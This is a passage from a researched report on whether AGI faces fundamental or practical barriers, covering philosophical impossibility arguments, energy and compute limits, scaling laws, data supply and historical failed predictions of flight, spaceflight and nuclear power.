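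Landgrebe and Smith argue that modelling complex systems would take a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and remarks that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith also rely on a textbook on complex systems by Thurner and colleagues. Rapaport notes that Thurner and colleagues reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as "algorithmic". He also doubts that Landgrebe and Smith's survey of known methods is complete, because it lists only three kinds of logic that a computer can handle and leaves out one that AI researchers at Buffalo had worked with for some 40 years.

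Landgrebe and Smith write that their opponents could use the book as a guide to the obstacles they would have to overcome. This is strange advice if the problem is impossible, because it treats the problem as one that is merely hard.

Rapaport's other main reply is that AGI may not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers have never had that reliability, and Rapaport would judge the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total than people do. Waymo's driverless taxis have carried paying passengers around San Francisco since 2023. This is some evidence that a car can cope with a complex environment without a complete model of it, though Waymo also employs people who can advise the cars remotely.

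He even suggests that an incomplete model may be necessary. Every model leaves things out, and a person who tried to take in everything around her would be too overwhelmed to act. He also rejects step 2, arguing that AGI doesn't need a copy of a brain. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that even approximate models of a complex system are bound to fail because they "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a serious problem for long-range predictions that are never updated. An error that doubles every two days grows about a thousandfold in twenty days, and weather forecasts for three weeks ahead are poor for this sort of reason. But forecasters take new measurements every day, so tomorrow's forecast remains good. Drivers also keep watching the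 road, so they don't have to predict hours ahead where every other car will be. An AGI could correct its errors in the same way, provided it noticed them in time.

Rapaport argues convincingly against a claim of impossibility, but he does not show that a good enough model is within reach. In 2024 he thought that language models only appeared to remember, reason and plan, and that AGI would need to combine them with other methods, such as explicitly programmed common sense. The epistemic version of step 4 could stay true for a very long time. A sceptic who expects people never to find the right methods can accept everything Rapaport says.

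### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, also argue that machines cannot handle novelty, but they start from how living things use objects. They rely on affordances, which are opportunities or obstacles that the surroundings present to a creature with goals. For example, a step lets us climb, and a locked door stops us from entering.

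Objects have many affordances, or possible uses. An engine block is made for a car, but people could also use it as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, store wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts on its corners. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all such uses in advance, and that one use doesn't follow from another. For example, someone who knows that an engine block can hold down paper can't deduce that it can crack a coconut.

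Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm can only deduce things from the categories its designers built in or its training made available. They compare it to a child with a box of Lego, who can build an enormous number of things but only by joining the bricks in the ways they fit together. A child who also has sticky tape and a cutter can do things that no list of bricks and joints would include. They conclude that organisms are not Turing machines, and that no system equivalent to one can achieve AGI.

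The best reply is that a machine doesn't need a list of uses if it can predict the results of its actions. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could discover how to open a coconut with an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They think this doesn't count, because someone had to supply the relevant facts. But each of these facts is useful for many other purposes, and none is about opening coconuts with engine blocks. A physics simulation needs even less information, because it can calculate what happens when a coconut strikes a corner from the shapes and materials, even if no programmer ever thought about coconuts.

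They then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, but it could not tell that this matters and that pushing the block to the left does not. If the solution took several steps, the robot would have no sign of progress until the coconut cracked. Success would depend on "blind luck over some unknown time scale". This gives a reason to expect random search to be slow, but a slow search is still computable. A robot that had already broken other things on hard corners would also have a reason to look for a corner. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), a review of robotics research, holds that a robot must learn affordances for itself, and describes models that do this by predicting the effects of the robot's actions.

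Roli and colleagues agree that robots can learn some things from experience. A four-legged robot, for instance, can learn a fast and steady gait from the forces it senses when its feet touch the ground. The robot produces this training data itself by practising walking. This counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim, in their 2026 essay, that machines cannot acquire practical intelligence, the know-how that operates below consciousness, because no suitable training data could ever exist.

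Machines have also used objects in ways that surprised their designers. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb in. When the hiders began locking the ramps away, the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The researchers had not known this was possible.

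Roli and colleagues argue that simulated organisms evolving inside a computer discover nothing truly new, because whatever they do is implicit in the rules of the simulation. They would say the same of the agents that rode on boxes. Riding on boxes was indeed implicit in the rules, but cracking coconuts on engine blocks is implicit in the laws of physics in much the same way. If fixed rules mean that the seekers' trick isn't truly new, then human inventions shouldn't be either, unless living things do something that no computer could simulate. Roli and colleagues believe that they do, and cite Penrose in support when discussing mathematical insight. But they don't identify a physical process responsible for this, so their argument needs the kind of undiscovered physics that Penrose was looking for.

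Roli and colleagues argue that organisms differ from AI systems in how they are organised. A living thing constantly maintains and repairs itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and it has goals of its own. They say an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, with no contribution from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that language models do have such a history, in the numbers they acquired during training and in the text of the current conversation. Jaeger continues the argument in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), claiming that artificial agents are not proper agents and never will be, because only living systems make themselves and so set their own goals.

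Even if Jaeger is right about that, AGI can take its goals from people. The robot doesn't have to want a coconut if someone has asked it to open one. It does have to set smaller goals along the way, such as finding a hard object, but chess programs already choose which pieces to attack without wanting anything. Roli and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone should want an AGI that chooses its own goals, since people might not be able to control it.

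## Could hardware, energy or data run out first?

Even if some training method could produce AGI, developers might run out of chips, electricity or data first. Most of these practical barriers can be measured, so we can estimate how close they are.

### Landauer's bound

Physics sets a minimum on the energy a computer must spend to erase information. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked it out in 1961. Imagine a memory that stores one bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule is in the left half for a 0 and the right half for a 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule on the left wherever it started. Someone could take out the partition, so that the molecule roams the whole volume *V*, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. In a volume *v* at temperature *T*, one molecule exerts an average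 pressure of *kT*/*v*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The work done by the piston is therefore

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v*, from *V*/2 to *V*, = *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, all of which ends up as heat. No device can use less, because erasing the bit cuts the memory's possible states from two to one. That lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2, so by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

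The MI355X, an AI chip that AMD released in 2025, draws up to 1,400 watts and can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At those rates, it uses about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is about 100 million times Landauer's bound.

The room for improvement is much smaller than that, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes hundreds of logic gates, and most gates lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 100,000. Chips also need extra energy to keep random thermal motion from flipping their bits, and they use a lot of energy moving data. Engineers may never get near the bound, but it doesn't limit today's chips.

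### The brain's computing power

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how many operations a second a computer would need to match it. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated the number in several ways. One method multiplies the signals crossing the brain's synapses, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second, by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

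| | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,400 W | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ J |
| Brain, low estimate | 10¹³ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹² J |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10¹⁵ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J |
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J |

The chip uses 14 times as much energy per operation as the brain on the middle estimate, 1,400 times as much on the high estimate, and one-seventh as much on the low estimate.

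Even the high estimate would not make AGI too expensive to run. Twenty chips could do 10¹⁷ operations a second at full speed. If each chip draws 1,400 watts and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, powering them would cost $2.80 an hour. The chips would cost more than that, but many workers cost more still. The forum post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a much worse case, in which every robot that an AGI controls needs 10,000 high-end chips. The electricity alone would then cost $1,400 an hour for each robot, and AGI would be possible but rarely worth using. Carlsmith's report doesn't rule this out. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, but gave a chance of just under 10% that it would take more than 10²¹.

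Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, write that language models use about 100 million times as much power as a brain, gigawatts compared with 20 watts. But a gigawatt data centre serves many people at once. If 50 million users share it, each accounts for 20 watts, the same as a brain.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

A chip reaches full speed only if its memory can supply numbers fast enough. Suppose a language model uses 100 billion 8-bit numbers to produce each token. The MI355X can read about 8 trillion bytes a second, so it can produce at most 80 tokens a second for a single user. Each number takes part in about two operations, so at that rate the chip performs 1.6 × 10¹³ operations a second, or 0.3% of its maximum. Serving many users together helps a lot, because the chip can read each number once and use it for all of them.

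The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for getting large models to run on modest hardware, bases his case against AGI on the problem of moving data. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help memory much less, because data still has to travel across the chip. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. Designers could easily add more arithmetic units, but those units would sit idle waiting for data.

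He thinks that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time changes, such as moving from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. He argues that going further would bring only trade-offs. He expected improvements in how engineers connect chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also argues that equal steps of progress in any field take exponentially growing resources. Exponential improvement in GPUs used to supply those resources, but now developers have to spend more money and use more electricity. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling could continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

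Chip specifications partly support him. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, did about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, using 300 watts. The MI355X does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵, using 1,400 watts. The energy per 16-bit operation therefore fell by a factof about four in eight years, which is still an improvement, though a slow one by the computer industry's standards.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied within a week in an essay summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). He accepts that the physical constraints are real, but argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also points out that today's models understate what current hardware can do, because developers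 trained them on older chips and had hardly begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

Fu's headroom is real but limited. Going from 20% to 100% utilization would give a factor of five, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit training might double that. Baobao Algorithm Notes, a blog on AI engineering, puts DeepSeek-V3's utilization at 36 to 37%, which would leave a factor of less than three before the switch to 4-bit. The gains can be much larger when a finished model runs on immature software. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that the output per MI355X chip running DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose by a factor of 110 in 26 days. The software must have been very inefficient at first, so a second gain that large is unlikely. SemiAnalysis also notes that memory usually limits how fast models generate text, so some of the unused arithmetic capacity is due to the bottleneck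 that Dettmers describes.

Neither of them shows how much computing AGI needs, and Dettmers's conclusion depends on that amount. If each step towards AGI takes ten times the resources of the last, someone two steps away needs 100 times the resources, and someone ten steps away needs 10 billion times. Diminishing returns make the second case hopeless, but we can't tell from them how many steps remain.

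Dettmers' definition of AGI is also more demanding than this report's, because it includes physical work. Much of his pessimism concerns robots, whose training data is expensive to collect. He argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support both her own brain and a larger one in her child. If he is right, that limit comes from pregnancy and digestion, so it would not apply to a data centre.

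He doesn't doubt that AI is useful. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where he debated Fu, he advised listeners to use AI agents or be left behind.

### What does it cost to halve a model's loss?

Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's error and its size, its data and the computing used to train it. Researchers measure the error as a loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 4.16 if the model gives the right token a probability of 1/64, and about 2.08 if it gives 1/8.

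In its simplest form, a scaling law is the power law

*L* = *A* / *N*^*α*,

where *L* is the average loss, *N* is the amount of some resource, and *A* and *α* are constants. Suppose that *α* is 0.1 and the loss starts at 4.16. Doubling the resource multiplies the loss by 2^−0.1, or about 0.933, and brings it down to 3.88. It takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much of the resource, to halve the loss to 2.08. Another halving takes another factor of 1,024, which makes more than a million times the original amount.

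Coveney and Succi quote exponents that OpenAI's researchers measured in 2020. These were 0.075 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computing. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing.

In the same formula with an exponent of 0.1, a method that lowers *A* by 10% helps as much as almost tripling the resources, because (1/0.9)¹⁰ is about 2.9. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that for today's kind of model the exponents are fixed, while changes to the architecture or data can improve coefficients such as *A*. If that is right, developers can still save a lot of money, but each later halving will take the same multiple of resources as before. They would need a different kind of model to lower that multiple.

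### Are the exponents too small?

Coveney and Succi conclude that, with such exponents, scaling cannot make language models accurate enough for science because the resources required grow too quickly. Monte Carlo, a standard method of scientific simulation, has an exponent of 1/2, so cutting its error to a tenth takes 100 times the computing, which scientists already consider painful. With an exponent of 0.1, the same improvement takes 10¹⁰ times the resources, and with 0.05 it takes 10²⁰ times. One of their examples is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025 at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Its writing was better, but they report no substantial gain in mathematics or science.

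The calculation is right, but it treats loss as a rate of mistakes. Much of the loss comes from text being unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", no reader can know which name comes next, so even a perfect model has some loss. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla law, which separates this irreducible part from the rest. They estimated it at about 1.7. The part that a better model can remove falls with exponents of roughly 1/3 for parameters and data, so halving it takes about eight times as many parameters and eight times as much data. Computing grows with the product of the two, so it must increase about 64 times, rather than a million times.

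Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) answer this objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* by showing that the irreducible part of the loss soon dominates as models grow. The total loss therefore falls more and more slowly, and the small exponents are the ones that matter in practice. They also argue that zero error should remain the target, because a good scientific method should approach the true answer as its resources grow.

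Even a language model that predicts text as well as possible has a loss above zero, because some details, such as a stranger's name, can't be predicted from the text before them. If the loss is 2.0 and the irreducible part is 1.7, halving the total is impossible, but it is also unnecessary. Learning to guess strangers' names would not make a model better at arithmetic. The small exponent of the total loss is therefore a poor guide to the resources needed to make a model reliable.

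*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar distinction for tasks. Each task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, but more context removes part of the shortfall, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the task. For example, even a person asked to suggest a good present for an unnamed friend will sometimes suggest a bad one.

Another reason Succi and colleagues expect small exponents is that the data are complicated. If we estimate a smooth surface from points on a grid, halving the spacing might cut the error by a factor of 16. That takes twice as many points in one dimension but 2^*d* times as many in *d* dimensions, so the exponent is 4/*d*. Language data seem to vary in about 100 independent ways, which gives an exponent of about 0.04, and rough data would make it smaller still. This plausibly explains why brute force takes so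 many resources, though it describes only one way of learning.

Small improvements in accuracy can also matter more than they seem to. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a task with many steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task that a model completes half the time has

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps. At 99% accuracy *H* is about 69, at 99.9% it is about 693, and at 99.99% it is about 6,931. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the possible task ten times longer. The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout and that the model never corrects itself. The paper found that accuracy did change during long tasks, and notes that models may correct their mistakes. This isn't a full answer to Coveney and Succi, because going from 99% to 99.9% still means making a tenth as many mistakes. It does show that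 a flattening curve of accuracy can hide a large increase in useful work.

Experiments confirm that larger models are more reliable, but not that reliability improves quickly enough with size. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested models of increasing size on general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. The larger ones were usually more accurate and less uncertain, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. These results don't answer Coveney and Succi, who already accepted that scaling helps but objected to the resources it requires. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) predicts that five kinds of failure will persist as models grow, including made-up facts and poor use of long texts.

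A system can also be more reliable than the model inside it. If a model proves a theorem correctly in one attempt out of ten, and a program such as Lean checks each attempt, 44 attempts will produce at least one correct proof about 99% of the time. Coveney and Succi suggest letting language models propose ideas while other components test them, and point to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves computer code in this way. Their argument is strongest where no easy and trustworthy check exists, as with most legal advice and much of science.

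### When would power, chips or data run out?

In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to be the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of chips, which would be limited mainly by advanced packaging and fast memory. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, that increase in computing would cut the removable part of the loss by a factor of about 4.6.

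In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute reported that they expected the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The International Energy Agency (2025) projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2024 but just under 3% of the world's electricity.

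Companies may find the extra power easier to get than this suggests. *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* (Ho et al., 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips it powers. An MI355X running all year uses about $1,200 of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, while the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so its owner can afford to pay double for electricity if that gets the chip running sooner.

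Growth at the recent rate can't last, though. Epoch AI found that the power drawn by the largest training runs was more than doubling every year. Starting from one gigawatt, twelve doublings would take a single run past 4,000 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity generation today. So growth has to slow within about a decade, and rising costs will probably slow it sooner. Slower growth will prevent AGI only if AGI needs more computing than the world can afford and nobody finds a way to build it with less.

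Data may run short earlier. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. Repeating the text could cover the difference, since experiments in 2023 found that up to four passes over the same data were nearly as good as new data. A sceptic in the essay *Will scaling work* claims that developers have 100,000 times too little data, and that neither repetition nor other one-off improvements can make up for it. That shortfall is far larger because the sceptic assumes a far larger training run.

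Models can also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, much as AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. This produces new data in mathematics and programming, but the method is harder to apply to running a business or comforting a patient, where good feedback is slow or a matter of opinion.

A shortage of text need not be permanent. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, about one three-millionth of the stock of public text. Evolution gives children a head start, and they also learn with their eyes and hands, but they show that some way of learning needs far less text than today's models do. The shortage would last only if engineers failed to find that way or a comparable one.

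### How would an unforeseen break show itself?

These estimates assume that scaling laws will continue to hold, and nobody fully understands why they hold. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) stated that researchers still lacked a robust explanation. Partial ones have appeared since. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) traces the power law for model size to the way networks squeeze many features into a limited number of dimensions, where the features interfere with one another. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data as

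*α* = *γ* / (2*β*),

where *γ* describes how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more context, and *β* describes how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with the distance between them. Researchers can measure both from text, so they can test the prediction. But a theory of why the loss falls is not a theory of which abilities a model will gain.

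Coveney and Succi use a simple calculation to show how a steady trend can reverse without warning. To estimate the slope of *x*⁴ at *x* = 1, a computer can find the values a small distance *h* on either side and divide their difference by 2*h*. The true slope is 4. With *h* = 0.1 the estimate is 4.04, an error of 1%, and with *h* = 0.01 the error falls to 0.01%. But in ordinary single-precision arithmetic, the improvement stops when *h* is near 0.001. The error then grows as *h* shrinks further, because the two values are so close that rounding distorts their difference. With higher precision, the error still starts to grow, but at a smaller *h*.

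If a language model hit such a wall, its loss would rise as developers added data, parameters or computing power. In 2025, Coveney and Succi found no sign of this across nearly six orders of magnitude, and in June 2026 Succi and colleagues reported that the scaling exponents were still positive. In a milder break, the loss would level off well above its irreducible part. To recognise that, developers would have to rule out ordinary mistakes such as bad data or a badly chosen training speed. They would also have to know how large the irreducible part is, which they can only estimate by fitting curves.

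Abilities could also stop improving while the loss kept falling. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing in Fortune (2025), recalls warning in 2022 that the argument for scaling had serious holes, starting with what its measures captured. *Foundational Challenges* notes that the trend in performance on narrow tasks can change sharply, or even reverse for a while, as models grow, so a flat result on one test is weak evidence of a general barrier. Flat results on many different tests, from several developers who had each greatly increased their computing, would be much stronger evidence. No such pattern has appeared so far, and measured abilities kept rising through September 2026.

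The leading companies publish few details of their training runs, so outsiders would probably first notice a break when a new and expensive model was hardly better than the last. GPT-4.5 looked somewhat like this in mathematics and science. But OpenAI was already making faster progress in those subjects by training models to reason at length before answering, so the disappointment showed the limits of only one way of using computing power.

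## How have past claims of technological impossibility fared?

People who dismiss the idea of an unknown barrier often point out that eminent scientists once declared flight, space travel and nuclear power impossible. Most of those scientists gave reasons, which were wrong in different ways. Other claims of impossibility have held for centuries, but people rarely compile lists of them.

### LeConte and the largest birds

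In May 1782, the French astronomer Lalande wrote that a person could never rise into the air because that would take wings of tremendous size (quoted in *Aviation Quotations*). Eighteen months later, two men flew over Paris without wings, in a hot-air balloon.

The geologist Joseph LeConte took more care. His article "The Problem of a Flying-Machine", which Popular Science Monthly published in 1888, argues roughly as follows:

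1. No animal much heavier than fifty pounds can fly. Nature has reached this limit and has never managed to pass it.
2. An animal is a far more effective machine than any we can hope to build, so a flying machine can't weigh more than fifty pounds either.
3. With its fuel and its engineer, a flying machine would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds.
4. So a true flying machine is physically impossible.

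The first step in LeConte's argument was wrong, though he could hardly have known it. In the 1970s palaeontologists described *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct flying reptile with a wingspan of about ten metres. Estimates of its weight run from about 150 pounds to more than 500.

LeConte's second step, treating the best that evolution had produced as a ceiling for engineers, was a worse mistake. An animal has to grow, feed itself and breed, and it takes off with the same muscles that keep it in the air. An engineer has none of these constraints and can burn petrol and use a propeller, which no animal has. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 weighed about 600 pounds without its pilot. Dettmers does something similar to LeConte when he argues from pregnancy and digestion that intelligence has reached a physical limit.

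### Newcomb and the cube law

The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued from geometry in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice as much weight. Newcomb thought this explained why insects fly so easily, while the condor is said to struggle after a heavy meal. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force.

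The geometry is right, but the area of a wing doesn't settle how much it can carry. The lift on a wing is

*F* = ½ *C ρ v*² *S*,

where *S* is the area, *v* the speed, *ρ* the density of the air, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. A machine of twice the size can make up for its heavier load by flying √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. A fully loaded Boeing 747 puts about a hundred times as much weight on each square metre of wing as the Wrights' machine did, so with an equally good wing it has to fly about ten times as fast. The Wrights flew at about 30 miles an hour through the air. Ten times that is 300, or about 550 at cruising height, where the air is less than a third as dense, and airliners do fly at about that speed.

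Newcomb returned to the subject of flight in the magazine *The Independent* in October 1903, prompted by the failure of Samuel Langley's flying machine at its first trial. He later reprinted most of the article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He explained that a flat plane moving fast enough could bear any required weight, but he could see no way to reach that speed because engines are heavy, and he considered only steam and electricity. Langley's machine had a petrol engine that produced 52 horsepower and weighed about 200 pounds with its cooling water, and the Wrights flew with only 12 horsepower.

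Newcomb also couldn't see how a pilot would land. He thought a pilot who slowed down would fall "a dead mass", and that not even the most imaginative inventor had shown on paper how to prevent this. But several people had already landed gliders safely. Otto Lilienthal made around 2,000 glider flights in the 1890s and landed on his feet, until a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights had made hundreds of glides in the autumn of 1902.

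Newcomb wanted a new metal that could form a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs only slightly more, but it would flop. The Wrights got stiffness from the arrangement of the parts. They set one light wing of wood and cloth above another and joined the two with struts and wires, so that the structure held its shape like a bridge.

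Alexander Graham Bell had already suggested that an inventor could escape the cube law by changing the design as the machine grew, in effect joining many small machines together. Newcomb accepted this and wrote that his law compared only machines built on the same model. A few pages later, he nevertheless claimed to have demonstrated, as completely as anyone could demonstrate "any physical fact", that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air. His law did not support such a broad conclusion, because it did not cover machines whose design changed with size.

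The Wrights first flew in December 1903, eight weeks after the article in The Independent. By October 1905 they had flown 24 miles without landing, so Newcomb's book was already out of date when it appeared. Many people still doubted the Wrights. Today in Science History's *Octave Chanute* reproduces a survey of aeronautics from March 1904, when hardly anyone appreciated what they had done. In 1911 Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's demonstration while reporting on a pilot who had just flown about 1,200 miles in stages.

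Newcomb had a better argument when he wrote that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". A bird steers itself, but a flying machine also has to lift its pilot. As with molecular assemblers, the natural example showed less than enthusiasts claimed. Thomas Jefferson had made the point more cautiously in an 1822 letter, also included in Aviation Quotations. He thought no law of nature ruled out steering through the air, since birds do it, but that doing so mechanically would need some principle not yet generally known.

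The people closest to success could also be pessimistic. Wilbur Wright admitted in 1908 to telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He doubted how soon flight would come rather than whether it was possible, and he went back to work.

### What Kelvin wrote

Lists of failed predictions usually include a remark by the physicist Lord Kelvin, "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", dated 1895. Nobody seems to have found an original source for it. *Lord Kelvin citáty*, a page on a Czech quotation site, lists a version of the remark among his best-known sayings but notes that people usually repeat it without any primary source.

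Kelvin did write something similar in 1896, when Major Baden-Powell asked him to join the Aeronautical Society. He replied on 8 December that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". In the longer text on QuoteWise, he also says he expected no good results from the trials. He went further in a 1902 newspaper interview, saying that no balloon and no aeroplane would ever be practically successful.

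Kelvin's letter expresses a lack of faith but gives no argument for it, whereas Newcomb gave a law and a calculation, so readers could find his mistake. People who expect an unknown barrier to AGI also offer a lack of faith without an argument. Kelvin's case shows that this is weak evidence, even from a great physicist.

### Bickerton on rockets

A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had once taught the physicist Ernest Rutherford in New Zealand, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1926 that shooting at the Moon was a foolish idea. To escape the Earth's gravity, he said, a projectile must travel at 7 miles a second. At that speed each gram has an energy of

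½ × (11,270 m/s)² × 0.001 kg ≈ 63,500 joules,

or about 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine, which he called our most violent explosive, yields less than 1,500 calories a gram. So even if it had nothing to carry, it would have only a tenth of the energy needed to get away.

His figures are correct, but the explosive doesn't have to get away. A rocket burns its propellant and leaves it behind, so the energy of many grams can go into lifting one. When a rocket of mass *m* throws a small mass d*m* backwards at speed *u*, its own speed increases by *u* d*m*/*m*. Adding up all these increases gives the rocket equation,

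*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *m*₀ is the mass at the start and *m*₁ the mass left at the end. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published it in 1903.

In theory, even nitroglycerine could propel a rocket away from the Earth. If an ideal engine turned all 1,500 calories per gram into motion, the exhaust would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second. To reach the escape speed of 11.27 kilometres a second, the rocket's starting mass would have to be about 24 times its final mass, so 23 kilograms of nitroglycerine could send one kilogram out of the Earth's gravity. The explosive would release about 145 megajoules. The escaping kilogram would receive 63 of these, and the rest would go into the exhaust, none of which would move fast enough to escape.

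Real rockets do worse because they also have to lift tanks and engines and push through the air. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent about 45 tonnes towards the Moon. The Soviet Luna 1 became the first probe to escape the Earth's gravity in 1959. Engineers had better fuels than nitroglycerine by then, but even hydrogen burning in oxygen gives only about a quarter of the energy Bickerton required.

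Bickerton proved that a lump of explosive can't propel its entire mass into space, but spaceflight doesn't require that. Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody can copy a brain particle by particle has the same weakness, because artificial general intelligence doesn't require such a copy.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the number of neutrons

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get useful power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed* notes that he added "with our present knowledge", which people quoting him tend to leave out. It also says some historians have suggested that he did foresee nuclear power and wanted to discourage people from attempting it.

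Rutherford had a good reason for the remark. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, while each proton carried only a few hundred thousand. But nuclei are so small that nearly every proton missed. At 250,000 electronvolts, roughly one in a billion had any effect, so the experimenters used about 15 million times as much energy as they got back. Better equipment could never have closed that gap, because most protons would still have missed.

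The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times, and by his own account it annoyed him. Walking around London soon afterwards, he thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and they travel through matter until they hit one. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, the resulting four neutrons could split four more, and the reaction would continue without further energy from outside.

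Whether such a chain reaction works depends on *k*, the average number of new splittings each splitting causes. One splitting leads to an average of *kⁿ* splittings in the *n*th round. If *k* is 2, the eightieth round alone splits about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand initial splittings lead to about 10,000 in total before the reaction dies out.

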